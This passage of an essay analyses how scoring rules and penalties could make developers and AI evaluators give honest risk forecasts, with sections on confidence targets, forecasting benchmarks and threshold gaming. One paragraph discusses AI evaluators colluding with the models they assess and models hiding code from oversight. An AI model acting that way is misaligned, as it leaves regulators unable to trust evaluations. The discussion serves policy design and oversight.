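A developer knows its own models best, but it also bears the cost of warning about them. Suppose the developer makes the forecast itself, and that a warning would cost it $50 million in delayed sales and extra security. Under the threshold score, its effective threshold is 20% plus $50 million divided by the score weight:

| Score weight, per point | Penalty for a false alarm | Penalty for a miss | Effective threshold |
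|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million | $40 million | Never warns |
| $100 million | $20 million | $80 million | 70% |
| $500 million | $100 million | $400 million | 30% |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million | 25% |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | 21% |

The agency needs a weight of $5 billion to keep the developer within one percentage point of the mandate. It would need a weight of $500 billion if it used only the Brier score and issued the warning automatically.

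Even a developer that followed the rules would pay heavily for being uncertain. If it put the chance at 25% and warned, it would expect to lose $750 million in penalties, on top of the $50 million. The agency could offset this by paying the developer a fixed sum in advance, which wouldn't change the incentive, but few legislatures would approve a scheme that gave a company hundreds of millions of dollars and then took most of it back.

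The penalties also work only if the developer can pay them. If the agency could collect at most $1 billion from a smaller company, a miss would cost the company no more than a false alarm, and its effective threshold for warning would be 52.5%.

Paying the developer $50 million for each warning would restore the 20% threshold at any weight. But the developer, like the river forecaster, would then have a reason to exaggerate its costs. If a warning cost it only $30 million and it was still paid $50 million, its effective threshold would fall to zero at a weight of $100 million.

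### Independent forecasters, audits and penalties for concealment

Independent forecasters are far cheaper to hire because they don't lose $50 million when they warn. But because they are paid less, smaller stakes can sway them. At $10,000 per point, a stake of $100 moves the effective threshold by one percentage point. A forecaster who expects $2,000 of consulting work from the developer if she stays silent has an effective threshold of 40%. The agency should therefore choose the forecasters itself and bar them from working for the developer for some time afterwards.

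Independent forecasters also depend on the developer for information. If the developer hides a worrying test result, they may honestly report 5% when they would otherwise have reported 30%. Abaluck proposes audits to check that the forecasters receive complete information. Penalties for deliberate concealment would range from large fines to criminal charges and the loss of permission to train or release models.

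Concealment is easier to prove than a dishonest forecast. A developer that believes the risk is 22% but reports 19% may leave no evidence, while a hidden test leaves files, and some employees will know about it. If hiding the test saves the developer $50 million and the agency has a 10% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter concealment. If audits raise that chance to 50%, a penalty just over $100 million is enough.

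These penalties can't be applied to a developer that never runs the test, so the agency must also specify which tests are compulsory. Full access also creates a risk for the developer, because it would expose the developer's secrets to an evaluator built on a rival's model. Abaluck would run the evaluators in secure facilities with no outside connection, and release only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

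An AI evaluator might collude with the model it evaluates. Abaluck suggests using evaluators from several makers, not telling developers which ones, and responding harshly to any sign of communication. He concedes that the agency probably can't entirely stop advanced models from hiding code, and says evaluators should allow for this in their forecasts. That seems hard to do well, because nobody knows how often a model hides code successfully.

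### Confidence targets

Paying an AI evaluator in dollars may not motivate it, but its makers can use a score to train it. A proposal for reducing *hallucinations*, the plausible but false answers that language models give, uses the threshold score in another form.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations persist partly because most tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know", much as the hit rate rewards a forecaster for warning every day.

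They suggest that each question state a *confidence target*, t. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but that penalty matches a target of two thirds.) If the model has a chance q of being right, its expected score for answering is

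q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t.

To compare this with the threshold score, multiply every entry by 1 − t:

| | The answer would be right | The answer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers | 1 − t | −t |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Higher scores are better in this table. Subtracting the left column from 1 − t and the right column from 0 turns the rewards into penalties. The penalty for answering is then 0 if the answer is right and t if it is wrong. The penalty for declining is 1 − t if the answer would have been right and 0 if it would have been wrong. These are the penalties of the threshold score, with an answer in place of a warning and a right answer in place of a flood.

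The same method works for warnings. Under a 20% rule, a forecaster would earn 1 point for a warning that came true and lose 0.25 for a false alarm. On Thursday, when the river forecaster puts the chance at 22%, she would expect to gain 0.025 points by warning. Disaster warnings call for low targets because a miss does more harm than a false alarm, whereas tests of knowledge usually call for high targets because a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

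Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the target, because a single model can then be the best at every target. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make their models, and no imperfect model will be best for every penalty.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

In 2025, Wu and colleagues trained a model with these rewards and a different target for each question, but its error rate hardly changed with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) attributes this to a step in the usual training method.

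In this kind of training, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The usual method subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the answers are right and half are wrong. The rewards are 1 and −0.11 for a target of 10%, and 1 and −9 for a target of 90%. The method turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The penalty can make a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

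They therefore removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, since very large penalties can make training unstable. This scaling doesn't change which choice is best for any target. By the end of training, the rewards were 1 − t, −t and 0, as in the table above.

He and colleagues trained a small model of about four billion parameters on 30,000 maths and reading comprehension questions. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the model declined from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but it was still overconfident at 90%.

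A larger model did better when all questions were pooled, with its accuracy falling short of the target by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. But on the set of factual questions it knew least about, where it could answer fewer than one in ten correctly, the average shortfall was 37 points. A model that is well calibrated on average could therefore still be badly overconfident about unfamiliar dangers.

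When He and colleagues used the rewards 1 − t, −t and 0 from the beginning, the small model failed to distinguish the targets. Following the target is the best policy under those rewards, but the differences between targets were apparently too weak for the model to learn it. An agency that trains its own evaluators would have to test whether they follow the directive, even if the score is sound in theory.

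Another approach trains the model to state its confidence along with its answer. Damani and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. They prove that this reward is twice the average of the 1 − t, −t and 0 rewards over all targets, just as the Brier score is twice the average threshold score. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version for medical decisions that uses the logarithmic score.

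The model that He and colleagues trained by Damani's method stated its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points. Someone who must warn at 1% could not use such figures to tell 0.5% from 2%, nor could someone who must warn at 20% tell 18% from 22%. On competition maths problems, the model trained on explicit targets responded to much smaller changes, though not perfectly smoothly.

He and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, and all their questions already had answers. Judging whether a model has solved a maths problem is also different from predicting whether a disaster will happen. Turtel and colleagues trained a model to predict real events. According to He and colleagues, Turtel and colleagues also left out the division by the standard deviation, so that large errors would count for more.

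### How accurate AI forecasters are

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasts with those of ordinary people and superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics. Epoch AI points out that the AI systems can't have memorized the answers, because they forecast events that haven't happened yet.

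Superforecasters led the best AI models by 0.017 Brier points in an earlier analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The models would trail by that much if the superforecasters had given the true probabilities and the models had been off by 13 percentage points on every question. The institute expected the models to catch up around November 2026.

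They seem to have done so sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but do not prove it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and have not competed since. The AI systems answer newer questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually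 Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster says that with so many AI entries, some will score well by luck.

Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench gives the AI systems the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, after allowing for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price. A system that copied the market would therefore have looked excellent. Abaluck's evaluators would have no market price to copy for many of their questions.

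Direct contests on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the outdated comparison. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question. Metaculus found that the lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points that summer. Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant. If the professionals gave 50% on a question whose answer turned out to be yes, a 20-point gap means the AI team gave about 41%, and a 0.26-point gap means it gave 49.9%.

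A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an agency would probably do better with a few proven evaluators than with as many as it could find. In September, an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Abaluck's plan needs harder forecasts than these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems were still behind the best people. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures a forecast from summer 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium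 Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year.

One event happening after a 5% forecast proves little, but errors that all go in the same direction are a serious problem. If several evaluators all underestimate the risk, their agreement offers no protection, and a directive based on their forecasts would trigger oversight too late. Abaluck sensibly advises supplementing the evaluators with superforecasters until the evaluators prove themselves, though superforecasters have made the same mistake about AI.

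### Gaming the threshold

A fixed threshold gives the developer a target to stay under. In the GPT-7 example, the forecast applies only to a release without certain safeguards. The developer could add a weak version of each safeguard and argue that the forecast no longer applied. The agency can prevent this by asking about the release the developer plans, with whatever safeguards it includes.

The developer could also influence the evidence. Abaluck wants evaluators to use prediction-market prices, but a developer who could lose $50 million from a warning could afford to move the price in a small market. Sempere and Lawsen report that in 2017 an obscure organization published a dubious poll about a Senate race in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a share in the incumbent's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. Evaluators should therefore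 give little weight to markets where a modest sum can change the price.

People who build AI forecasters also look for weaknesses in scoring. Metaculus reports that some entrants noticed it was using a continuous scale to score questions whose answers had to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft delivered. They put all their probability on the whole numbers and gained points without knowing any more about the outcomes. Metaculus now converts such questions to a discrete scale when it finds them.

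These are good reasons to test a scheme before relying on it, but developers could still game a scheme without a numerical threshold. A developer that decides for itself what "plausible" means can wait as long as it likes to warn without breaking a rule. With a published threshold and a record of every forecast, an auditor can at least check whether forecasts cluster just below 20%.

### Disasters that cannot be scored

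The threshold score fails for human extinction. A forecaster who warns can be penalized for a false alarm, but one who stays silent can never be penalized for a miss, because nobody would be left to score her. Under a 20% rule, her expected penalty is 0.2(1 − p) for warning, where p is her probability of extinction, and zero for silence. Even if she is 99% sure of extinction, the score gives her a reason to stay silent.

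People would survive a smaller catastrophe and could settle the payments, but the agency would wait far too long for a useful track record. The agency could still check whether the forecasts are consistent. The chance of a million deaths can't exceed the chance of a thousand from the same cause, and the chance of an event within 12 months can't be lower than its chance within 6 months. An evaluator that fails these checks is unreliable, though one that passes may still be wrong.

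The agency can also score the steps that lead to a disaster. Suppose an evaluator gives a new model a 40% chance of passing a demanding virology test. It puts the chance of a biological disaster within a year at 1% if the model passes and 0.1% if it doesn't. Its overall forecast is

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.1% = 0.46%.

The agency can soon score the 40%, but it has no comparable way to score the other two figures. If the 1% should have been 5%, the overall risk would be 2.06%. An evaluator with a perfect record on virology tests would then fail to trigger oversight under a directive to intervene above 1%. Scoring forecasts of the more frequent events in Abaluck's plan has the same limitation. It can expose a bad evaluator, but success at predicting release dates is little evidence about the risk of a pandemic.

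The directive may work better if it is tied to the virology test itself and requires stricter safeguards whenever the forecast chance of a model passing is above 20%. The agency could then score the same forecast that triggers the safeguards. People would still have to judge beforehand how dangerous a model that passed would be, but they could publish that judgement and revise it as evidence came in. They could take the evaluator's estimate of the chance of the final disaster into account, but the agency wouldn't act on that estimate alone.
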